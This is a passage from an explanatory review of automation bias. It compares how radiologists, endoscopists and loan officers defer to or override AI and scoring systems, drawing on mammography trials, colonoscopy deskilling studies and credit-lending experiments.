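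Without AI, the three least experienced readers, all trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology, rated 19 of 30 spots as "certainly normal". When the AI falsely marked the same spots, they gave only seven that rating and recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of nine. Board-certified radiologists' "certainly normal" ratings fell only from 18 to 14, a difference that could be chance. The three specialists in neuroradiology gave that rating 19 times both with and without the false marks.

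The trainees also gained the most when the AI was right. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though the drop was not statistically significant. An aneurysm can be fatal, so a hospital might accept more follow-up scans to find more aneurysms. Kim and colleagues did not test what happens when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of their readers trusted that the vendor had tuned it for high sensitivity and showed little concern about misses, an attitude likely to lead to omission errors.

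*Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation* cites a chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues in which wrong AI results led radiologists to raise more false alarms. According to the 2026 review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians in another chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after the researchers had told them the system was unreliable, and experts were affected too. The same review found no comparable experiment on ultrasound, where the operator interprets the image while producing it. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a committee of the European Society of Radiology, lists lung nodule detection among the tasks in which wrong AI output has misled radiologists.

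Many studies of AI assistance cannot answer this question because their participants never see the software make a mistake. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) tested emergency physicians on X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung, using only cases in which the AI was right. After an AI alert, the physicians ordered a CT scan in about two-thirds of the subtle cases they had first missed. This is a substantial benefit, but physicians who are this willing to act on an alert could also order CT scans for healthy patients when the alert is false.

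### Does experience protect?

In most of these experiments, experienced readers were less likely to follow wrong advice. After a wrong suggestion, the very experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment chose the correct category more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. In Pesapane's experiment, when the wrong advice came first, the least experienced pair followed it in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced pair in 30.0%. With only two readers in each group, individual differences could easily explain that gap. Among the pathology experts Rosbach and colleagues tested, those with more professional experience and more belief in their own ability also relied less on the AI.

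Senior readers are also susceptible to automation bias. The very experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment still chose the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion, and the NHS readers' detections fell by nearly half despite their long careers in screening.

Experience may also protect against some errors more than others. The neuroradiologists who were unmoved by false marks were not tested on aneurysms the AI had missed. Dratsch and colleagues found a clear advantage for experienced readers when the AI suggested too high a category. On their measure of bias towards such suggestions, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4 and very experienced readers 1.2. A specialist who knows what a harmless vessel loop or calcification looks like can dismiss a false mark. That knowledge is less useful when the AI marks nothing, and no experiment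 here shows that experience prevents radiologists from missing what the software missed.

### Is a missing mark worse than a false one?

Comparing results with and without wrong output suggests that it often misleads radiologists, at least in mammography. The table also includes an older CAD study reported in Patient Care, a magazine for doctors. Doctors in that study found 37.4% of the cancers the software hadn't marked when they worked without it, and 30.1% when they used it. For the cancers it had marked, the rates were almost the same, at 82.7% without the software and 83.1% with it.

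| Experiment and readers | The software's error | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues, experienced readers | Cancer not marked | 71% | 39% |
| Older CAD study in Patient Care, doctors | Cancer not marked | 37% | 30% |
| Taib and colleagues, experienced readers | Harmless tissue marked | 21% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced readers | Harmless vessel marked | 63% | 23% |
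| Kim and colleagues, very experienced readers | Harmless vessel marked | 63% | 63% |

For the brain scans, "correct" means that the reader rated the vessel as certainly normal, which is a stricter test than clearing the patient.

The double-reading experiment loosely fits the pattern. When a first reader, human or AI, had missed a cancer, the second reader missed it too in 32 of 52 cases (62%). Second readers let 201 of 394 false alarms (51%) stand. But a cancer that one reader misses is usually hard to see, so many second readers might have missed it even without seeing the first reading.

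The contrast in the NHS experiment is also hard to interpret because the readers' unaided performance differed so much between the two sets of scans. Working alone, they found ten of the 14 unmarked cancers, so they had plenty of room to get worse. They cleared only three of the 14 healthy women whose scans the software had falsely marked, so false marks could hardly have made them worse. The trainees reading brain scans started from a much higher level and did get much worse. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that a missing mark does more damage than a false one for experienced mammography readers, while a false mark can be just as misleading for novices.

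The total effect of each type of error also depends on how often it happens. In the earlier invented screening example, the low threshold left six cancers unmarked and the high one left 18, while false marks were far more common at both. If a missing mark cut detection by 32 percentage points, as it did in the NHS experiment, readers would miss about two more cancers at the low threshold and about six more at the high one. Nobody has shown that the 32-point drop applies to ordinary screening.

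AuntMinnie quotes the NHS researchers as advising vendors to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false marks. They added that the number of marks should not increase, since median reading time rose from 25 seconds on scans with no marks to 34 seconds on scans with four or more. These aims conflict for any given program, because lowering the threshold adds marks. Readers who see more false marks might also become more likely to dismiss true ones, like the 13 cancers that second readers dismissed. A vendor can reduce both missed cancers and false marks only by making the program more accurate.

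## Does deference cost cancers in real screening programmes?

The NHS readers' sensitivity to cancers the software had not marked fell from 71% to 39% on a test set in which the software was wrong on almost half the scans. In a screening programme it is wrong far less often, and it also marks tumours that radiologists would otherwise miss. Deference increases the number of missed cancers overall only if radiologists miss more by trusting the software where it marks nothing than they find because of its marks.

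### CAD in the United States

American clinics adopted CAD, the older marking software, before anyone had measured that balance in everyday practice. The Food and Drug Administration approved it for mammography in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

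A single radiologist usually decided whether to act on CAD's marks. Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by almost 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20. Recalls rose by 32%, according to NIH's press release on the study, *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007). Radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every cancer that CAD marked.

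Fenton and colleagues found more recalls and biopsies without clearly more cancers, which is the pattern commission errors would produce. But they compared facilities over time rather than individual decisions, so they could not trace any particular recall to a mark.

Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more practice with CAD and were reading digital images. About four-fifths of the 625,625 mammograms in their data were read with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, specificity was almost the same, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. CAD no longer led to extra false alarms, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of its marks, but it did not bring the expected gain in detection.

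One result from this study looks more like omission errors. Among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to call a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had not marked it. They advise caution about the sensitivity result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists used CAD at some sites and not at others, so the patients may have differed, and only 12% of their readings were done without CAD. The comparison also does not separate the cancers that CAD marked from those it missed.

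CAD did better in an English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Most of the 31,057 women had their mammograms read by two radiologists and, separately, by one radiologist with CAD. Of 227 cancers, the pairs found 199 and the single readers with CAD found 198, though the single readers had a slightly higher recall rate (3.9% against 3.4%). On these figures, CAD could replace a second reader. But no group had a single reader without CAD, so the trial could not show how many cancers CAD helped a single reader find or caused them to miss.

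### Modern AI in four screening programmes

Results with newer software have been better. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, compared scans that radiologists chose to read with AI with scans they read without it. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) describes a US study of general radiologists and breast specialists, led by Matthew McCabe of the AI company DeepHealth. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen.

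| Study | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Recall rate without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | 5.0 | 6.4 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| PRAIM, Germany | 5.7 | 6.7 | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| General radiologists, US | 3.8 | 5.0 | 9.1% | 10.4% |
| GEMINI, Scotland | 9.7 | 10.7 | 4.5% | 5.0% |

The MASAI recall rates come from an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, and the German and American figures include statistical adjustments. Radiologists found more cancers with AI in all four programmes, so any harm from deference is unlikely to have outweighed the software's benefit. Deference could still have led radiologists to miss some cancers, and whether it did depends on what they could see and when.

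In MASAI, the AI assigned each scan to one or two readers and marked suspicious areas for them as they read. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it could detect a net loss of cancers but not how often a radiologist dropped a correct suspicion. Cancers that screening misses often surface before the next round as interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The uncertainty range was 35% fewer to 18% more, which rules out the researchers' preset limit of a 20% increase but not a smaller increase. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

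Sensitivity was also higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8%, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, so it rises even if some of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers occurred. Some of the other extra cancers may have been found years early, and some may be overdiagnosed. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

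In the American workflow, general radiologists saw the AI's output while they read, and a "Safeguard Review" then sent scans that they had not recalled but the AI had flagged as suspicious to a breast specialist. With this help, their detection rate was close to that of the specialists, who found 4.8 cancers per 1,000 with the same workflow and did not improve significantly on their own earlier rate. The study covered more than 577,000 mammograms at 109 sites, according to *Study Shows AI Can Bring Specialist-Level Breast Cancer Detection to More Patients* (Axente, 2026), a page on DeepHealth's website.

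Some of the added cancers may have been found by the specialists who did the extra review, not through better reading by the general radiologists. The general radiologists also knew about the review, and McCabe's team acknowledged that this may have affected how many women they recalled. The team had no data on interval cancers or other missed cases, so it could not have detected any omission errors. The study could show that the workflow found more cancers, with about 11 extra recalls for each additional cancer, but not whether anyone deferred.

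*Large Mammography Study Shows AI-Aided DBT Bolsters Cancer Detection* (Hall, 2026) describes a retrospective American study of more than 100,000 three-dimensional mammograms. It also found higher detection with AI, but without more recalls. That average gain does not show whether radiologists deferred to the AI either.

GEMINI prevented deference during the initial reading. Two readers, and an arbitration panel where necessary, reached a decision on each woman's scan without seeing the AI's output. Reviewers saw it only if the AI recommended a recall and the human readers had decided against one. This happened 1,345 times among 10,889 women. From these cases, the reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. In four of the 11, the scan had already gone to arbitration without leading to a recall.

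The reviewers rejected the AI's recommendation 96% of the time, often because an earlier mammogram showed the same feature unchanged. De Vries and colleagues also simulated replacing one of the readers with AI, and estimated that this could cut human readings by up to 31%. They note that the simulation could not fully show how radiologists would change their behaviour if they worked that way.

### What the German study shows about trust

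PRAIM shows deference in practice most directly because its software intervened at two points, with the "normal" tag before the reading and the "safety net" alert after it.

The alert appeared for 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their verdict on 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the recalls that followed an accepted alert found a cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. Following the software helped on average, although 337 women without cancer also came back for tests. Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of the scans. They do not yet know how many cancers were among the 1,156 scans where radiologists rejected the alert, so they cannot say whether those rejections were good judgement or under-reliance.

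The "normal" tag could cause omission errors. The study allows a rough test of whether it did, because the software processed every scan, including those that both radiologists read without it.

| Scans that the AI classed as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither did |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
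| Cancers found | 20 (13 per 100,000) | 25 (23 per 100,000) |

Radiologists found cancers in these scans little more than half as often when at least one of them used the AI viewer. This would be expected if the tag led them to overlook cancers. But they sent just as many of these scans to a consensus conference and recalled just as many women, which suggests the tag did not make them generally less willing to question a scan. The cancer counts are also so small that the difference could be due to chance.

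The two groups differed in other ways too. Radiologists chose the viewer for each scan, and some read the "normal" scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and changed their main analysis to correct for it. The raw counts in the table are uncorrected.

Even if automation bias caused the whole gap, the loss would be small compared with the gain from the safety net. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found 36 cancers among the AI group's "normal" scans instead of 20. The safety net led to up to 204 diagnoses in the same group of women. Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if radiologists had deferred completely and read none of the "normal" scans, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study.

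### When do the gains outweigh the losses?

With AI, readers can miss many more of the cancers that the AI misses and still find more cancers overall. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 women in a programme have cancer and the AI misses 100 of the cancers. Without AI, readers would find 71 of those 100. With it they find only 39, as in the NHS experiment, which is 32 fewer. Suppose also that the AI's marks raise detection of the other 900 cancers from 85% to 90%, or from 765 to 810. Readers find 45 more of those, so they find 13 more cancers in total.

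The balance depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. The next table keeps the same detection rates and changes only that number.

| Cancers the AI misses (of 1,000) | Lost through deference | Gained from correct marks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 47.5 | +31.5 |
| 100 | 32 | 45 | +13 |
| 135 | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| 200 | 64 | 40 | −24 |

If a software update raised the AI's misses from 100 to 200, a programme that had been detecting 13 more cancers with the AI than without it would instead detect 24 fewer, even though its readers trusted the software exactly as much as before.

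Such shifts are plausible. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the older software version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. If any lower score counted as a miss, the example's net gain would be 2 cancers with the older version and 26 with the newer one. That update was an improvement, but a change of the same size in the other direction would remove nearly all the benefit.

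Changes to the X-ray equipment can have a similar effect. In GEMINI, the AI recommended recalling 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in earlier data from the same site, and de Vries and colleagues suspect that new software on the mammography machines may be partly responsible. The AI's vendor had advised recalibrating it before the study, but there was no time. The team then postponed further changes to the machines until the study ended, which an ordinary clinic could not do indefinitely. In PRAIM, the vendor updated the AI models three times, so the published figures are averages over several versions. A programme would need to keep measuring the AI's misses to notice if deferring to it had begun to do more harm than good.

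The example probably overstates the harm from deference, because it assumes that unaided readers would find 71% of the cancers the AI misses. In ordinary screening, many of those cancers are hard for anyone to see. In PRAIM's control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, only 25 of the 1,202 cancers they found (2%) were in scans that the AI had classed as normal. Radiologists who trusted every "normal" tag would therefore have missed few of these cancers. But the vendor had tuned the tag to miss very few cancers, and software that marks only more suspicious regions would leave more cancers unmarked.

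The break-even point also depends on assumptions about the readers. If deference cut detection of the unmarked cancers by 10 percentage points instead of 32, the AI could miss a third of all cancers before readers did worse with it. If correct marks added only one percentage point of sensitivity instead of five, a miss rate of 3% would cancel the benefit. Specialists may be closer to the second case, since they have less to gain from the marks. The American specialists' detection rate did not improve significantly. A team of good readers could miss more cancers with the same software that helps general radiologists.

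### Rare cancers are easier to miss

Cancer is also far more common in test sets than in real screening, which affects deference. In most of the laboratory experiments, half or more of the women had cancer, whereas in a screening programme it is usually fewer than one in 100. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. A radiologist who has cleared hundreds of scans in a row may stop searching sooner, or want stronger evidence before recalling a woman. Readers would therefore probably find a smaller share of cancers in practice than in a test, with or without AI. Nobody knows whether the gap between aided and unaided readers would widen or narrow.

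AI changes how rare cancers are in the scans that a radiologist reads. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, quotes an editorial on Gommers's eye-tracking experiment by Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School. Wolfe gave an example in which 0.4% of women have cancer. If AI removed the safest-looking half of the scans, the rate among the rest would only double, to 0.8%. Cancers would still be rare, so it would be hardly any easier for radiologists to stay alert while reading the remaining scans.

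The effect is much larger on scans that the AI classed as normal. In PRAIM's control group, radiologists found one cancer per 4,300 or so of these scans, but one per 80 of the others. The AI viewer had a tab that presented the "normal" scans one after another for quick reading. A radiologist could work through that list for months without seeing a cancer. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on "normal" scans and 30 seconds on scans with no tag or alert.

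The prevalence effect and automation bias both reduce detections on such a list, and PRAIM cannot separate them. Reading quickly may also be sensible when the software is nearly always right. But as the software becomes more accurate, the cancers it misses become rarer, so radiologists have even less reason to expect them and less practice at spotting them.

### Two readers who see the same AI output

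A second reader adds most when the two readers' errors are independent. Suppose that each reader finds 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working alone and 39% after seeing its output. The chance that at least one of them finds such a cancer depends on who has seen the AI's verdict:

| Who sees the AI's output | At least one reader finds the cancer |
|---|---|
| Neither reader | 92% |
| One reader | 82% |
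| Both, with independent errors | 63% |
| Both, and both miss the same cancers | 39% |

Most of these figures are too high for real screening, since a tumour that one reader overlooks is often hard for the other to see as well. The comparison still shows why a second reader adds less protection when both have seen the same unmarked image. In the last row the second reader adds nothing, although the programme still records two readings. In PRAIM, one of the two radiologists read without the AI's output for 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, and both used the AI viewer for the rest. The trial's main comparison combines the two arrangements, so it does not show how many cancers an unaided second reader kept from being missed.

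An independent reading is valuable because people and AI tend to miss different cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a study led by Suzanne van Winkel in which AI missed some cancers that human readers caught but found a similar number that the readers missed. In ScreenTrustCAD, where the radiologists could not see the AI's results while reading, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, with 4% fewer recalls. The radiologists might have added less to the AI's reading if they had seen its marks first.

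AI does not always make people's mistakes more alike. In *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked medical novices to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans, then simulated panels in which a third person voted if the first two disagreed. Without AI, the panels' accuracy fell 0.06 short of what independent errors would have given, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall was only 0.02 when the novices had AI advice while diagnosing, but rose slightly, to 0.07, when they had used AI only during training. The novices who had advice while diagnosing rejected it about two-thirds of the time when it was wrong, so they were not simply copying it. People who deferred more might well share more errors.

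### Do doctors lose skill over time?

All of this assumes that radiologists could still read as well without the software. If routine use erodes their skill, comparisons between assisted and unassisted reading will gradually make the software look better, because the unassisted readers will have become worse. Radiologists would also be less able to notice the software's errors.

The most worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths in the bowel on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after AI came into routine use. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This is consistent with a loss of skill, but a before-and-after comparison cannot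 rule out other changes in the patients or the clinics.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

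| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the range of uncertainty narrowly excludes a decline as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues saw, but not a smaller one. Each doctor had performed between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI, and years of daily use might have a different effect. Several of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the final phase, so the results for that group are less certain.

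Skill can also grow with AI. He and colleagues gave one group of novices AI advice on the first 15 of 30 lung scans and then took it away. On the last 15, they were ten percentage points more accurate than novices who had never had AI, and they found more of the cancers. In colonoscopy, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also found that doctors who had trained with AI performed better later, but the study included only six doctors.

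Novices with AI could be more accurate overall and still miss more cancers. In another of He and colleagues' experiments, novices who had AI only while diagnosing were right 75% of the time, compared with 68% for those without it, but their sensitivity (the share of sick patients they caught) was nine percentage points lower. Their higher accuracy came from correctly clearing more healthy patients. Only the novices who had AI during both training and diagnosis did better with healthy and sick patients alike, and their gain in sensitivity was small enough that it could be chance.

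The learning experiments and the colonoscopy studies measured different things. A novice who sees many mostly correct verdicts gets something close to teaching, whereas an experienced doctor already has the skill and may stop practising it. Neither He's lung scans nor the colonoscopy data show what happens to a mammography reader who works for ten years with software that is usually right.

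## How much room does a loan officer have to disagree with the credit model?

A radiologist who disagrees with the software can usually act on their own judgment. A loan officer may need a written reason, a manager's signature or a separate manual procedure to depart from the model's recommendation, and some officers have no authority to depart from it at all. Those officers follow the model because their employer requires it, even when they disagree, so their deference is not automation bias. If officers and a model nearly always agree, the lender's procedures may explain the agreement better than the officers' psychology does.

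### Green, yellow and red

Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, studied how German lenders handle consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then 13 interviews with 19 experts. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, researchers, and staff of the financial regulator and of Schufa, the main German credit bureau.

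The lender's system combines the bank's own data with a credit bureau's score and displays its recommendation as a traffic-light colour.

| Colour | Recommendation | What normally happens | Room to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Approve | The front-desk adviser approves the loan | Some lenders let staff refuse because of a bad feeling about the applicant |
| Yellow | None | The adviser passes the case to a risk analyst | The analyst weighs further criteria and decides largely independently |
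| Red | Refuse | The adviser turns the applicant down | Staff can start a manual review in special cases |

Accounts of the adviser's authority differ slightly. HIIG, the research institute that ran the project, writes in its summary, *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), that front-desk staff make decisions only in exceptional cases, not when the data are clear. Züger and colleagues write that front-desk staff, and especially risk analysts, have a mandate to overrule the system. Both can be true if an adviser who disagrees with a red light sends the application for manual processing instead of approving it on the spot.

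An adviser who follows a green or red light may therefore trust the system, or may only be doing the job as the bank has defined it. The system gives the analyst no verdict on yellow cases, although the colour is a hint that the applicant is doubtful. The adviser's main choice is whether to start a manual review, so an adviser who trusts red lights too much will start too few. Management sets the rules behind the colours, so it influences how often staff face these choices. A wider yellow band, for example, gives analysts more cases to decide.

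One credit risk expert insisted to Züger and colleagues that people make the decisions and the rating is only one factor. But the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Schufa that a decision can count as automated even when a person makes it, if that person draws strongly on the score.

### Applicants who fit no data field

The interviewees' best examples of justified overrides involved facts that the system could not record. In one, a man close to retirement applied for a loan with his partner. His pension would start in ten months, and a severance payment he had accepted from his employer would easily cover the gap. The system treated him as having no income, so it would have recommended refusal however large the payment was. In another, parents on parental leave wanted a home loan. Their adviser thought the bank could not lend to them until a colleague found their situation perfectly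 understandable and suggested processing everything by hand.

In both cases the bank's staff had good evidence that the model lacked, which is when a person's disagreement is most useful. But the parents got their loan only because somebody looked beyond the form and a colleague agreed. People who apply online may have nobody to do that. One banking expert complained that the online forms have no free-text field, so an applicant cannot mention a severance payment, and the bank refuses the loan without learning of its mistake.

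Staff can also use their discretion badly. A business adviser described a credit department that was wary of a sound customer because another borrower in the same industry had once defaulted. Züger and colleagues relied on interviews with experts and did not count overrides or compare repayments, so their study shows that staff have some freedom to disagree, but not how often they use it or whether lending improves when they do.

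Several interviewees called the recommendation system "AI". Managers explained that it applied fixed if-then rules without machine learning, though one of its main inputs is a score that the credit bureau calculates outside the bank. The confusion could affect how staff treat a refusal. The rules contain no field for severance payments, which gives staff who know this a clear reason to step in, but someone who believes the software has learned from thousands of earlier borrowers might assume that it has taken those payments into account. HIIG warns that staff who do not understand the system may accept its recommendations uncritically or question them too much. The wrong label does not always lead to deference, since the adviser in the severance case called the system AI and still saw exactly where it went wrong.

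### A slider for trade creditors

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model. The 428 lenders were trade creditors, suppliers that let customers pay for goods after delivery. They had more than 7,000 customers each on average and bought credit scores from a company called Credit2B. Credit2B used a neural network to predict whether a customer would pay on time, then used that prediction to calculate a credit line, the amount it recommended letting the customer owe.

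Some of the suppliers' employees had to follow the machine's credit line strictly, some could make small changes, and others needed approval from senior management to depart from it. Most also used Credit2B's report in their loan approval paperwork. At the end of November 2018, a randomly chosen half of the suppliers received a slider that started at the machine's line and could be dragged towards "conservative" or "aggressive". Moving it changed the figure in the report, so employees could act on what they knew about a customer and still file the document their employer required.

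Departures from the model's recommended credit line then rose 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. Costello and colleagues could not see how suppliers moved the slider, so they compared the amounts lent with the amounts recommended. These already differed by 62% on average, although about a quarter of the loans matched the recommendation almost exactly. Suppliers without the slider therefore also had some discretion, and the experiment tested the effect of adding more. Suppliers with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, which shifted lending towards customers with lower scores.

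Payment defaults fell 13% more in the slider group than in the control group, even though the slider group lent more to customers with lower scores. A default here meant an overdue bill, which is often much milder than a business failing to repay a bank loan. Credit scores from another company, Experian, also improved by two to three points more, on a scale of 0 to 100. The slider group did better only with privately held customers that had no social media accounts. With all other customers, the two groups of suppliers did equally well. This suggests that the suppliers' own knowledge helped most where Credit2B had the least data.

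The slider made credit risk worse among customers that many suppliers were competing for. Suppliers with the slider also saw a much larger rise in orders, so they may have accepted late payment to win business. Costello and colleagues could not confirm this because they could not link the orders to particular customers. If suppliers did make that trade, some of these overrides were reasonable despite the late payments, because the model predicted only late payment and the suppliers also cared about sales.

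The experiment followed payments for only two months, and the researchers had not registered in advance which types of customer they would compare. The slider also came with an email and a webinar that encouraged suppliers to use their private information, so this encouragement may have affected the results as well as the permission to disagree. Even so, the random assignment makes it likely that some suppliers had been following the machine's credit lines despite good reason to reject them, at least partly because their procedures made disagreement difficult.

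### Deciding before the score appears

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, found that staff kept thinking for themselves once a credit score was available at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. Its loan officers visit applicants and gather figures themselves, for example by counting the tables a restaurant serves at lunchtime. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then considers the application. If the committee cannot decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer back for more information.

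The experiment ran for four months in eight branches. As each discussion began, a research assistant randomly assigned the application to one of three procedures. In the control group, the committee decided without a score. In the first treatment group, the committee saw the score, an estimate of default risk, before it started. In the second, the committee made a provisional decision without the score, knowing it would see the score immediately afterwards and could then change its decision.

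Committees in the control group failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. Scores reduced that share by 4.6 percentage points across the two treatment groups. Referrals to regional managers fell by almost half, so the scores gave local committees more authority in practice.

Before seeing any score, committees in the second treatment group reached a decision on 3.9 percentage points more applications than the control group. After they saw the score, the difference was 5.2 points. About 75% of the gain therefore came from expecting the score. Committees almost never revised their provisional decisions after seeing it.

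BancaMia's model calculated the score from information already in the application file, so the committees could have worked out much of it themselves. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that the prospect of a score gave members a reason to use what they already knew. A loan officer might be less inclined to exaggerate the prospects of a friend's business if colleagues are about to see an independent estimate. A hesitant committee might be more willing to decide if it expects the score to help justify the decision later. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Information and Agency Effects of Scores* (2013), Paravisini and Schoar argued that the result could only mean that scores reduced the loan officer's information advantage over the rest of the committee. The 2015 version leaves the exact mechanism open.

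Committees also seem to have worked harder when a score was available. They spent 0.76 minutes longer on an application, 16% more than the usual 4.7 minutes, and most of the extra time went to difficult cases. The researchers did not time the provisional and final decisions separately, so the evidence for extra effort before the score appeared is indirect. Committees made more provisional decisions, and few of those decisions changed.

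This is the opposite of complacency, but it is weaker evidence that the members resisted automation bias, because they had few occasions to disagree openly with the machine. The score came with no recommendation to approve or refuse, and committees rejected only 0.3% of the control applications they decided. They mostly adjusted the loan size instead.

Their provisional decisions may not have been fully independent of the score either. By the third month, committees were reaching decisions just as often without a score as with one. Paravisini and Schoar think the members had learned to infer the score from the file. If so, they could have deferred to it before seeing it, and comparing their decisions before and after they saw it would not reveal that. But compared with similar branches elsewhere, the eight branches had fewer defaults and more profitable loans during the experiment, so the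 committees probably had not discarded useful knowledge to match the score.

### How lenders limit overrides

Lenders commonly require a written reason for each override, approval from someone more senior, or both. Some also cap the share of decisions that may depart from the model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, gave detailed advice on these controls in *Credit Scoring Models* (1997). The OCC withdrew the document in April 2026, but the definitions in it are still useful for understanding override rates.

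The OCC divided overrides into three types. A policy override applies a special rule management has set for certain applications. An informational override relies on facts outside the model, such as a large deposit at the same bank or, in the German example, a severance payment. An intuitive override is based on gut feeling. The OCC wanted banks to set a maximum override rate, specify who could override a score and when, and track how the resulting loans performed by type of reason. It also wanted them to phase out overrides that had not proved effective.

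It measured the two directions separately:

High-side override rate = applicants refused despite scoring above the threshold ÷ all applicants above the threshold

Low-side override rate = applicants approved despite scoring below the threshold ÷ all applicants below the threshold

Some banks sent scores in a middle band, say from 190 to 210, to an analyst, much like the German yellow cases, and left them out of their override figures. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended using the top of the band as the threshold. Suppose that 600 applicants are green, 150 yellow and 250 red, and that staff refuse 12 of the green applicants and approve 90 of the yellow and five of the red.

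| Treatment of yellow cases | High-side override rate | Low-side override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 12 of 600 (2%) | 5 of 250 (2%) |
| Counted as below the threshold | 12 of 600 (2%) | 95 of 400 (24%) |

The low-side rate rises from 2% to 24% even though no decisions change. A bank with a 5% cap would comply under the first method and far exceed the cap under the second. Published override rates are hard to compare unless lenders explain how they count such cases.

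A more basic drawback of caps is that they limit how many of the model's errors staff can correct. If a model is wrong on 80 of 1,000 applications and the lender allows 50 overrides, at least 30 errors will remain even if staff judge every case perfectly. But the cap also protects the lender from staff who would otherwise make hundreds of bad overrides. Whether it helps overall depends on how good their judgement is, and a lender that enforces a low cap from the start will have little data on that.

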